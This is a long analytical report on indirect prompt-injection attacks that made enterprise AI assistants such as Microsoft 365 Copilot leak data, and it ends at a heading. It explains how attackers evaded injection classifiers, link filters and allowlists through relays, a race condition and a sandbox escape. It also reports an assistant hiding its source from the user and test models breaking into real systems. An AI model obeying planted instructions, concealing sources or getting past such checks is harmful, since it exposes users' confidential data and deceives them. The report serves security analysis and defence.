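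In SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, Atlassian said the attack works only if a user gives Rovo untrusted content. The company compared this to phishing and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. The comparison fits RovoBlast, where someone has to click a stranger's link, but it is less convincing for a support ticket, because the customer puts it into Jira and the employee has to deal with it.

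Atlassian's own guidance could also have given employees too much confidence. Atlassian Community's *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* gives the short answer "No" because Rovo filters and scans files before their content reaches the model, but PromptArmor's file got past these checks.

### Getting planted text retrieved

An attacker also needs the assistant to retrieve the attacker's text, unless an employee uploads it or clicks a link that carries it. A mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, and the assistant reads only a few per question. If an employee asks about the merger, the assistant will probably not retrieve a stranger's email about office furniture.

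Attackers can make the assistant more likely to retrieve their text by writing about subjects that employees often ask about. They don't have to guess the exact words, because the assistant also searches by meaning. A single text can cover several subjects, as in EchoLeak, where Ravia's team wanted one email to match many possible questions. An outsider may learn enough from a company's website or job advertisements to choose sensible topics.

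Some requests do little to filter what the assistant retrieves. If an employee asks for this week's meetings, every meeting that week is relevant, including the planted one. A request to summarize unread mail has the same weakness. Calendar attacks therefore need little knowledge of the victim, because the attacker can pick a date for the invitation instead of guessing which subject the employee will ask about, as they would with a planted document.

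Planted text also has a new chance to work each time the employee asks a question, without the attacker sending anything more. Suppose that each question has a 5 per cent chance of retrieving the text, and that the model follows it one time in five once retrieved. Each question then gives the attacker a 1 per cent chance, the same as a single attempt in the earlier calculation, and 200 independent questions give about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. These numbers are only an illustration, and assuming independence favours the attacker, because a model that has ignored a piece of text once may well ignore it again. The attacker can also send the same invitation to more employees with almost no extra effort, as Nassi and colleagues point out.

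Retrieval therefore delays attacks more than it prevents them. It protects an employee who asks a few narrow questions better than one who asks for a summary of everything each morning, and vendors encourage such daily summaries.

### Instructions that last or spread

In most of these attacks, the planted text affects one conversation. It can affect others if it stays in the mailbox or calendar and the assistant retrieves it for a later question, but deleting the original item removes it from future searches.

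An instruction that gets into an assistant's memory can outlast both the conversation and the item it came from. Greshake and colleagues first showed this in mock applications. Johann Rehberger later demonstrated it on a real product, the web version of Gemini, so Nassi and colleagues did not repeat the attack.

Brodt and colleagues think the name "prompt injection" is now too narrow for such attacks. They prefer "promptware", meaning instructions that behave like malicious software, and divide an attack into seven stages. Persistence is the fourth stage, and movement to other applications or users is the sixth. In their abstract, they report that at least 21 attacks among 36 studies and incidents passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they put the number at 15 or more. Both counts include researchers' demonstrations, so they don't show how many attacks criminals have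 carried out.

For an instruction to spread from one assistant to another, the first has to include it in an outgoing message, and the recipient's assistant has to retrieve and follow it. Researchers have shown this only in the laboratory. Greshake and colleagues did it between simulated mailboxes, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi later built a worm, Morris-II, that spread between email assistants in a test environment.

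The worm in *Invitation Is All You Need!* is rated "critical" but remains a proposal. The assistant would leak the victim's contacts, and the attacker's server would then send each contact a new malicious email. An approval prompt for outgoing mail would not stop the worm, because no assistant would have to send a message. If the assistant had to send the copies itself, the worm would need to get past that prompt at every new victim.

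## How the data leaves the company

Planted instructions are useless to an outsider until the data reaches a place where the outsider can read it. An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave the company through the assistant. Email is the obvious example, but Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email by itself when EchoLeak worked. It could only write an answer on the screen of an employee who had already signed in.

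That answer was enough to send data out of the company, because the links and pictures on the displayed page make the browser contact other computers. Assistants that save files, run code or open web pages can leak data in more ways. Others can write to a calendar event or support ticket that an outsider can open, so the outsider can read the data without it leaving the company's own systems.

In all these channels, text that the model wrote either determines which outside computer a program contacts or ends up where an outsider can read it. A company counting its assistant's outbound channels has to look for both kinds, and a list of the tools labelled "send" will miss most of the channels.

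### How a request for a picture can carry data

When a web page includes a picture, the page usually holds only the picture's address. The first part of the address identifies a server, and the rest, which can be almost any string of characters, identifies the file. The browser requests the file from that server and displays whatever comes back. Whoever runs the server can log every address that browsers request.

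Suppose the merger price is $41 million. An assistant following an outsider's instructions can embed a picture in its answer, with an address that points to the outsider's server and includes the price in the file name. The picture doesn't exist, but the browser still requests it, and the outsider's server logs the price as part of the address. The employee sees a broken image or nothing at all. Many web servers accept addresses of about 8,000 characters, so a single request can carry more than a page of text. Marketing companies have long used the same mechanism to track who opens a newsletter, by putting a tiny picture with a different address in each copy.

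A link can carry data in the same way, but someone has to click it. Ravia's team started with a link while developing EchoLeak, then switched to an image because browsers fetch images automatically, which turned a one-click attack into a zero-click one. Researchers had already reported leaks through this channel in other products, and Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of them.

### Allowlists and relays

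The usual protection against such requests is an allowlist, a list of permitted sites. The operator of a web page sends the browser a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that can list the sites from which the page may load images. The browser then refuses to request images from any other site. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so an attacker cannot get round them by rewording an email, as they might with a filter that judges language.

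However, an allowlist has to include every address the product needs. The one Microsoft used for Copilot in early 2025, which Ravia published, had about 30 different entries, because Copilot displays icons, pictures and previews from many of Microsoft's services. Several entries covered every address under a domain. One of these admitted all of SharePoint Online, Microsoft's service for hosting company sites and files, where an attacker can set up a site just as any customer can.

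The browser also checks only the address it contacts itself. Some websites accept an address from a visitor and fetch it on the visitor's behalf. A chat program may do this to show a preview of a link, and a search engine may do it to find pictures similar to one the visitor has chosen. If a service like this is on the allowlist, an attacker can put the address of their own server inside the permitted address. The browser contacts the permitted service, which then contacts the attacker's server and passes on the data.

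Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, and the permitted service acts as a relay. It is another confused deputy, since it is allowed to contact any site on the internet and does so for anyone who asks. An allowlist with 29 harmless entries and one open relay gives hardly more protection against this kind of leak than no allowlist.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

EchoLeak got past several protections. One was Microsoft's classifier for "cross-prompt injection attacks", which should have stopped the planted email before it reached the model. Ravia's team worded the email's instructions as if they were for the recipient and never mentioned an AI system, and the classifier let it through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. More examples would help only up to a point, because planted instructions can look like ordinary work,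 as they did in Miggo's calendar attack on Gemini.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers before showing them to the employee. Chat models format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that allows more than one way to write a link. Microsoft's filter recognised the common form, which puts the address right after the link's text, but missed a form that lists the address separately. It also missed images written that way.

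The allowlist then blocked the image request, so the team searched the permitted domains for a relay. SharePoint worked as one only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, worked without an invitation.

The employee might still have noticed something odd if Copilot had cited the stranger's email. But the planted text included an instruction not to refer to the email, and Copilot followed it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee could not have distinguished the result from an ordinary broken link or image.

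Microsoft could permanently fix two of these faults by updating its link filter to recognize the missing notation and by closing the Teams relay. The classifier has no such permanent fix, because an attacker can always try another wording. But the theft needed every step, so closing the relay was enough to stop this version of it even if the classifier kept missing such emails.

The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or employee behaviour that would have prevented it. Ravia's team reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it in April, finished the fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, the day the research came out. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral used only public information and did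 not reproduce the attack, so the evidence that it worked comes from Ravia's team and from Microsoft's decision to fix the flaw.

### SearchLeak, June 2026

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) described a one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search, which finds emails, meetings and files. The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Such links can include a search query, so that clicking one opens the results directly. Copilot treated the query as instructions to carry out as well as words to search for, so an attacker could write a request and the employee would submit it by clicking the link. Anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag the link because it really did lead to Microsoft.

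Varonis used the same kind of entry in RovoBlast and Reprompt. In both, the outsider's words passed as the employee's own request, so the injection classifier mattered less than it had in EchoLeak.

Microsoft also had a protection against dangerous output. When Copilot finished an answer, the product wrapped it in a code block, which makes a browser show formatting commands as plain text instead of acting on them. But Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so if an unfinished answer contained an image, the browser requested it immediately, before the product added the code block. Engineers call this a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

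The allowlist was the last obstacle, and Varonis got past it through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing lets people search with a picture by giving its web address, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture to analyse it. The browser was allowed to contact Bing, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server. In the demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email. Many services put login codes in their subject lines, and an attacker who has such a code may be able to get into another account.

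Bing was already on the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025. Anyone who read that list could have asked whether each service on it would fetch an address supplied by a visitor. Varonis now recommends that review. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft did one after EchoLeak, but if it did, it either missed Bing's picture search or judged it safe.

Microsoft had fixed the flaw earlier in June, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. Varonis doesn't say when it reported the flaw to Microsoft, and it describes no real theft by this route. The Hacker News reports in *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) that Microsoft called the flaw critical, but that the numerical severity scores were lower and differed from each other.

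Varonis argues that every step in the attack was necessary. The relay and the race condition are familiar web faults, and without the injected request an attacker could not have put an image into Copilot's answer. Varonis is right about the attack it built, but the click turned out to be replaceable.

### ReLeak, December 2026

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three zero-click attacks on Copilot. Like EchoLeak, all three started with an email that the employee did not have to open. The work came from Cato AI Labs, which is Ravia's team, renamed after the network company Cato Networks bought its parent firm in September 2025.

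Microsoft's injection classifier failed in all three cases. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot does not carry out blunt commands from an email, but it accepted instructions that resembled legitimate requests. Ravia's team had reported something similar about the classifier 18 months earlier, and Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made".

#### The image

Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image through Bing, whose servers passed the data to an outside server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click. This attack used an email instead of a link.

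Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, after the June repair of SearchLeak. That repair had therefore left at least one usable route through Bing. It may have fixed the search link or the race condition and left the relay alone, which would still have stopped SearchLeak. A vendor that fixes one step of an attack can truthfully announce that the attack no longer works, even though a new attack could still use the other steps.

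#### The generated file

Copilot can also create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. In Cato's attack, it saved a file containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's systems, which process stored files in the background, followed the link, so the employee did not have to open the file. In Cato's tests, the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat had ended, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026).

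The protections that EchoLeak and SearchLeak had to get past were of little use here. A filter that removes links from the chat does not check saved documents, and the browser's allowlist does not apply to requests made outside the browser. The data had already left by the time the answer appeared, so an employee who became suspicious at that point could not have stopped the leak.

#### The code

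For some tasks, such as spreadsheet calculations, Copilot writes a short Python program and runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the program from everything else. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves this sandbox. Cato's researchers broke the isolation, and the program sent confidential data directly to an outside server, without needing a picture or a relay.

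A broken promise of this kind matters because a company deciding whether to let Copilot run code on its financial data has no practical way to test the sandbox and will rely on the documentation. Companies can also build their own Copilot agents in two other Microsoft products, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, and these agents can use the same code interpreter. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

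#### How Cato found the flaws

Cato's researchers directed AI agents to search for these routes. The agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals, and adjusted the next attempt. A filter's refusals can therefore help an attacker, because each one hints at what to change. Attackers with their own Copilot licence to practise on can use the same method.

Faisal (2026) matches each ReLeak repair to its attack in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

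| Attack | What the employee does | Outbound channel | Where the first outgoing request starts | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asks Copilot a question | Image, relayed by Teams | Employee's browser | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicks a link | Image, relayed by Bing | Employee's browser | Date not published | June 2026 |
| ReLeak, image | Asks Copilot a question | Image, relayed by Bing | Employee's browser | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
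| ReLeak, file | Asks Copilot a question | Link in a generated file | Microsoft's servers | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Asks Copilot a question | Program run by Copilot | Microsoft's servers | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

Microsoft took four to seven weeks to repair the sandbox, depending on exactly when Cato reported it. The image route took longest, 12 to 16 weeks, even though Varonis had published a similar one in June. Microsoft made all the ReLeak repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. When Cato published its findings, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

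### Requests that start in the browser and requests that start on a server

Where an outgoing request starts determines which protections can act on it and who has a record of it. An image request starts on the employee's computer, so it is subject to the browser's allowlist and crosses the company's network, where a firewall or monitoring system may detect it. A request from the vendor's servers is not subject to that allowlist and does not cross the company's network.

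The security company Radware had shown this in September 2025 with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which spends several minutes gathering material and then writes a report. The user had connected Deep Research to a Gmail account that held a message with hidden instructions. When the user asked it to go through the mail, it collected personal details from another message and opened a web address containing them. It used its own browsing tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Radware had reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI had fixed it in early August.

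Earlier attacks on chatbots mostly needed a link or an image to appear on the user's screen. In ShadowLeak, nothing had to appear on the screen, and the user's employer had no traffic to inspect. Both points are also true of ReLeak's file and code attacks, but those attacks work differently. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research opened the address with a tool intended for that purpose. In ReLeak's file attack, Copilot only saved a document, and a separate Microsoft system contacted the outsider later.

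#### What the company's own records can show

Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), on a Brazilian forensic investigation site, lists the records an investigator would want after such an attack: external emails from the period, Copilot answers containing image addresses, the browser's requests to outside domains, and the log of Copilot's mailbox and file searches. The investigator would then look for an email, an innocent question to Copilot and an outgoing request whose timestamps fit one sequence.

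This plan is sensible for the image attacks, but even there the outgoing request would be hard to recognise. The browser contacted Bing or Teams, not the attacker's server, and an office of any size sends huge numbers of such requests every day. Because web traffic is encrypted, a network log normally shows only that a computer contacted Bing, not the part of the address that held the data. Some companies decrypt employees' traffic to inspect it, and they could search for unusually long addresses that contain a second address.

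SearchLeak left a better trace because the link the employee clicked contained the attacker's request. That link might survive in the browser's history or in the message that delivered it. Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot search links that contain formatting commands or instructions about images.

The file attack would leave no outgoing request in the company's network logs. It might leave the file in OneDrive, where an investigator could read the link and see what had gone out, but somebody would need a reason to look at a document that the employee may not know exists. The code attack might leave nothing similar to find, since the program ran in Microsoft's sandbox and sent the request from there. The company could check whether a suspicious email had arrived and whether Copilot had retrieved it, but only Microsoft could know what the sandbox had sent.

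These gaps also affect how much the statement that no attacks are known should reassure a company. The company could in principle search its own records for a leak through the browser, but for a leak through the vendor's servers it has to rely on the vendor having kept the right logs and examined them.

### When the outsider can keep asking

In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ShadowLeak, the outsider wrote the instructions in advance and waited for the result. This limits the attack because the outsider does not know what is in the mailbox. The instructions have to be general, and the model selects the item that best fits the description. If that item is worthless, the outsider has to send another email or get another click.

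In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, a post for the research group of the data-security company Rubrik, Lahav (2026) describes an attack called ChatMate. It begins when an employee asks Copilot about a malicious document. The document causes an escape from Copilot's sandbox and connects an outside attacker to the employee's chat. The attacker can then send Copilot requests, read its answers, and decide what to ask next. Lahav calls this remote prompt execution and presents ChatMate as its first public example.

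An outsider who can see the assistant's answers can use each one to choose the next question, instead of writing every request in advance as in a one-way attack. After learning that the company is planning a merger, for example, the outsider can ask for the price, then for the lawyers' concerns, and then for the names of the other bidders, guessing less each time. The outsider can still get only what the employee has permission to see, as in the one-way attacks, but will get much more of it.

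A two-way connection also changes what a defender has to catch. A one-way attack puts all its instructions in a single text, so a filter that recognises that text stops it. With ChatMate, the first document only has to open the connection. The requests for data come later and can look like any employee's questions, because the outsider can adapt them to Copilot's earlier answers.

### Do new features create new channels?

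Faisal concludes from ReLeak that every new capability given to an assistant gives data a new way to leave. Antipov likewise writes that Copilot's newer abilities to act on its own have added possible channels. The file and code attacks support this view, since an assistant that cannot create files cannot leak data through them, and the sandbox was a possible exit only because Copilot had become able to run programs.

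The other three Copilot attacks, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image attack, used two features that were not recent additions to the assistant: a picture in an answer and a Microsoft service that would fetch an address. Teams and Bing already fetched addresses for people's ordinary use, and this became dangerous when Copilot's page was allowed to contact them. Varonis notes that the relay in SearchLeak belonged to a class of fault more than ten years old. A company that worried only about the latest features would have missed the channel that researchers used most often.

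New features can also combine with old services in ways that leak data. Suppose an assistant has three ways to produce an address, such as a link, an image and a saved file, and four services will fetch addresses for it. Engineers then have 3 × 4 = 12 combinations to check, and a fourth way to produce an address would add four more. The developers of Bing's picture search had no reason to think about Copilot, and the developers of Copilot may not have known everything Bing would fetch. Each team could have tested its own product carefully and still missed the combination.

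A new feature adds a channel if it lets the model's text determine where some software sends a request, or makes that text appear somewhere an outsider can read it. The ability to read scanned documents does neither, so it gives an outsider another place to plant instructions but gives the data no new way out. Creating files added a channel only because of the background processing, which many people would not have thought of as part of the feature.

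An assistant's memory can make a leak more likely by carrying an outsider's instruction into a later conversation in which an outbound channel is open. Memory is not itself an outbound channel, because it does not contact anyone. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a set of Copilot flaws that Varonis made public in August 2026 and Microsoft has repaired. The attack combined malicious links with false entries planted in Copilot's memory.

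The published cases don't show how often new features leak data. Security researchers tend to test new features and usually publish only when they find a leak, so a list of disclosures will make new features look worse than they are. In at least one case, Microsoft's own description of a feature was unreliable, since the code sandbox was supposed to have no network connection.

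## How often attacks succeed and whether thefts have occurred

Security researchers built all the Copilot attacks described so far, and none of their disclosures names a company that lost data to one. The disclosures prove that such attacks were possible, but to judge the danger, a company also needs to know how often attempts succeed and whether criminals are making them.

### A flaw, a demonstration and a theft

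A flaw is a fault that could let an outsider obtain data. If a vendor confirms and repairs one, that is good evidence it existed. In a demonstration, someone uses the flaw to extract data, usually from a test account, which shows that the attack can work under those conditions. A theft has a real victim, and proving one takes evidence from outside the laboratory, such as server logs or stolen data found in the possession of someone unauthorized to have it.

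Published accounts often blur the difference between thefts that are possible and thefts that have happened. *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes SearchLeak as allowing attackers "to steal sensitive data, including emails and authentication codes". A reader could easily conclude that somebody had stolen them. In its own record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft answers "No" to whether anyone had exploited it.

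Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, grades evidence about attacks on AI agents, with separate levels for controlled experiments, observations of real systems and confirmed incidents. Under this scheme, evidence for every step of an attack does not show that anyone has carried out the whole attack. For example, criminals could plant instructions on web pages, assistants could obey such instructions in the laboratory, and Copilot could have had an open channel for sending data out last summer, without any theft having occurred.

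### What the severity scores measure

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and SearchLeak 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue of software flaws, scored both 7.5. Microsoft and the NVD used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which calculates a score from the answers to eight questions about a flaw. They gave the same answers to five of the questions for both flaws: the attacker works over the network, needs no special conditions, needs no account, can take a great deal of confidential data, and does not make the service unavailable. The scores differ because of the other three answers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's answers for EchoLeak, Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has the NVD's, and a change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) has both sets for SearchLeak.

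| Flaw | Scored by | Must the victim act? | Scope | Loss of integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | No | Changed | Low | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak | NVD | No | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft | Yes | Unchanged | None | 6.5 |
| SearchLeak | NVD | No | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |

When the scope is unchanged, the score is an impact figure plus an exploitability figure, rounded up to one decimal place. A high loss of confidentiality alone gives an impact of 3.60. Exploitability is 3.89 if the victim does nothing unusual and 2.84 if the victim has to act. The two SearchLeak scores are therefore

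3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, rounded up to 6.5

3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, rounded up to 7.5

Microsoft's answer fits the published attack better, because the victim had to click a link. The NVD entered its answer on 8 June, a week before Varonis explained the attack, and Microsoft's one-sentence public description did not mention a link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes that the NVD ever gave a score of 7.5, but that score appears in both the change log and The Hacker News.

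The EchoLeak dispute is mostly about scope. A changed scope means that the harm reaches something outside the authority of the faulty component. It gives the impact more weight and multiplies the total by 1.08, so that EchoLeak comes to

1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) ≈ 9.3

EchoLeak crossed from one system into another if Copilot and the mailbox count as separate systems, but not if both count as parts of Microsoft 365. Microsoft answered this scope question differently for EchoLeak and SearchLeak, although both flaws exposed mailbox data through Copilot. If Microsoft had rated SearchLeak's scope and integrity as it rated EchoLeak's, SearchLeak would have scored 8.2. The click that SearchLeak requires therefore accounts for only 1.1 of the 2.8 points between Microsoft's two scores.

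Microsoft also rates flaws in words, on its own scale, and it rated SearchLeak "critical" despite the score of 6.5. It gave the same rating to two Copilot flaws, one that scored 5.3 (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-24299*, 2026) and one that scored 9.3 (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025). Administrators normally use these ratings to decide which repairs to install first, but Microsoft repairs Copilot on its own servers, so they have nothing to install. None of the scores measures how many attempts would succeed.

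### Success rates in tests

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a web tool and a company knowledge base containing one secret. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post that contained invisible instructions to look up the secret and send it out through the web tool. The researchers used 89 templates for these instructions and presented each in 12 forms, including plain text, a Hindi translation and several encodings. They ran each of the 1,068 combinations once on every model.

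The attack worked 72.4 per cent of the time on xAI's Grok 4, 28.3 per cent on the largest Qwen3 model and 6 per cent on Claude 3 Haiku. It never worked on several other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. Larger models were not reliably safer. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on attacks drawn from 194,331 written by the public, and also found no link between size and security. Models that reasoned more before answering were more secure.

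Rall and colleagues sent the agent directly to the planted page and used no filter, which made the attack easier than it would be against a company. However, they did not adapt the wording to each model, and some of the templates had been public since 2023. A model that resists old, fixed wording may still be vulnerable to an attacker who studies it.

#### Microsoft's email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that Microsoft helped to run. Participants wrote emails to a simulated employee whose assistant could send messages. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant's context, get past the active defence, and make the assistant send specified text to a specified address. At the hardest level, that text included a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned how far each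 attempt had got, so they could adapt their attacks. They were not penalised for failed attempts. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

The contest recorded how far the attempts in the first phase got, in rounded numbers:

| | Defence missed the email | Defence caught the email |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant tried to send a message | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
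| Content was also right | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 attempts in the last row of the middle column succeeded, or 0.8 per cent of the total. Nearly 12 per cent of the emails that the defences caught would have worked, compared with 1.7 per cent of those they missed. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off in which wording that hides an instruction from a filter also tends to make the model less likely to follow it.

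The success rate is different when counted by team instead of by attempt. At the hardest level, with GPT-4o mini as the model and every defence active, 16.6 per cent of the teams that tried eventually extracted the forecast. The organisers strengthened the defences in the second phase, and no team beat the full set on that model, though this phase used only the two simplest levels.

#### Newer models

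Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed contest attacks on models that had not taken part. GPT-4o made the forbidden call 58 per cent of the time, GPT-5 mini 47 per cent, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning 22.8 per cent. These rates are not comparable with the contest's 0.8 per cent, because the email no longer had to get past a separate filter. A better comparison is with older agent benchmarks, which use small sets of fixed templates. GPT-5 failed at most 0.2 per cent of the time on those, so the contest attacks raised its measured failure rate more than a hundredfold.

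In a test of new attacks, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 emails using techniques from the contest. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4 mini (18 per cent) and ten on GPT-5.2 (2 per cent). GPT-5.4 did not revise the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

Anthropic's result from August 2026 was even lower, with no successes in 720 attempts against its latest models in auto mode. If the true rate were 0.4 per cent, 720 straight failures would still happen about one time in twenty, so the result is compatible with any rate up to roughly that level. This calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the 720, and Rehberger's attack, which worked 80 per cent of the time a few weeks later, did not resemble them. Both results concern a programming agent, and the contest and the web-tool study used agents that the researchers had built themselves. None of these tests measured Copilot or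 Gemini as companies use them, with the vendor's filters and a real mailbox.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, as calculated earlier. At the 2 per cent success rate measured for GPT-5.2, 35 independent attempts are enough for a better than even chance.

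Independence means that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. In practice, attempts on the same company have a lot in common. Suppose that half of all companies have a filter that always catches a certain kind of email, while at the other half each email has a 2 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent, but a hundred emails to a company chosen at random now succeed with probability

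½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

At a company with the filter, the hundredth email is as useless as the first.

The contest results show this kind of unevenness. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed 89 failed attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 426. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation would also have been about 89, so some teams and levels must have had far better odds than others. The average also leaves out teams that never succeeded.

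Contest participants, however, had an advantage over many real attackers because they could see which step had failed and change their wording. A criminal who emails a real company usually sees nothing after a failure, and each failed email might alert somebody. But a criminal with a Copilot licence can test drafts in private, so the first email a victim receives may be the five-hundredth draft. A success rate averaged over all drafts would then badly understate the danger of that email.

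Companies also share weaknesses, because thousands of them use the same assistant behind the same vendor's filters. Wording that works on one will probably work on many others until the vendor blocks it for everyone. An average success rate of 1 per cent could therefore describe an attack that hardly ever works, or one that works nearly everywhere for a few days and then stops. The second would be far worse for companies targeted during those few days.

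### Injections found in real use

Brodt and colleagues catalogue 36 "incidents" from February 2023 to January 2026, 21 of them from 2025 or later, but most are researchers' demonstrations. These include all eight cases involving workplace tools, among them EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ForcedLeak. The catalogue's first financial loss was in November 2024, when someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. Freysa was a public game in which players tried to do this, and the winner typed messages to the agent directly. The case shows that messages can get an agent to transfer real money, but it was neither an indirect injection nor a theft of company data.

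In April 2026, Google reported the results of searching Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion public web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injections. Gemini sorted the matches, and researchers then checked them by hand. Most matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and text meant to keep AI systems away. A small number aimed to steal data, but these were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

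Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the rise could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, so the scan did not cover the emails, invitations and shared files that an outsider would use to reach a workplace assistant.

In the same month, the security firm Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten examples from live websites. They included attempts to trigger a $5,000 payment, delete files and obtain a secret key. The last may have been part of a hacking exercise, because it mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in such exercises. Another example was an instruction to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows". Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world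 action executes", but the examples show only the planted text, not whether any assistant obeyed it, and Sewani names no victim.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise reported in March 2026 that malicious sites contained injections seeking sensitive information. These reports show that people other than researchers are attempting such attacks. Google had found the injection text on web pages, which is evidence only of attempts, but Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that Google and Forcepoint had found injections "being executed against production AI systems".

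Criminals have also published harmful add-ons for AI agents. Matsuoka cites a study of 98,380 "skills" (packages of instructions and code that users install) that confirmed 157 as malicious, some of them built to steal data. Matsuoka gives this the same grade as confirmed break-ins because the packages were real and harmful, but finding a malicious package does not show that anyone lost data to it.

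None of these sources identifies a company that lost data because an outsider's instructions took over its workplace assistant. Microsoft marked SearchLeak as not exploited, and did the same for the two Copilot flaws that STAR Labs lists. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation of EchoLeak in June 2025.

### Why silence is weak evidence

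One explanation for the lack of confirmed thefts is that they are rare. Google notes that attackers weigh the effort and resources an attack requires against its benefits, and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable. A criminal who can get into a mailbox with a stolen password has little reason to experiment with the assistant. Security companies also have a strong incentive to find and publish the first confirmed case, because it would bring them a great deal of attention.

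The other explanation is that thefts have happened and nobody noticed. A company's records may show little sign of a leak. A company that later learns a rival knows its merger price may suspect an employee or a stolen password long before it suspects a summary that Copilot wrote months ago. If it finds the cause, it may prefer not to publish it.

Organisations miss even conventional break-ins. Matsuoka reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models could reach these systems because a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not detected the activity, although the models had used ordinary weaknesses that defenders have decades of experience watching for.

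A simple calculation shows how much the silence can rule out. Suppose that each theft has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. After ten thefts, the chance that none has come to light is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

After a hundred thefts, the chance that none has been discovered is about 0.6 per cent. On these invented numbers, the lack of known thefts is good evidence against hundreds of thefts but poor evidence against ten. The evidence against hundreds also depends on the thefts being discovered independently. If they all passed through a server whose requests nobody records, a hundred could go undiscovered as easily as one.

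Microsoft's "No" for SearchLeak is real evidence that no theft took place if Microsoft searched all of Copilot's outgoing requests before giving that answer. It could also mean only that no customer had complained.

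## What protects against a leak

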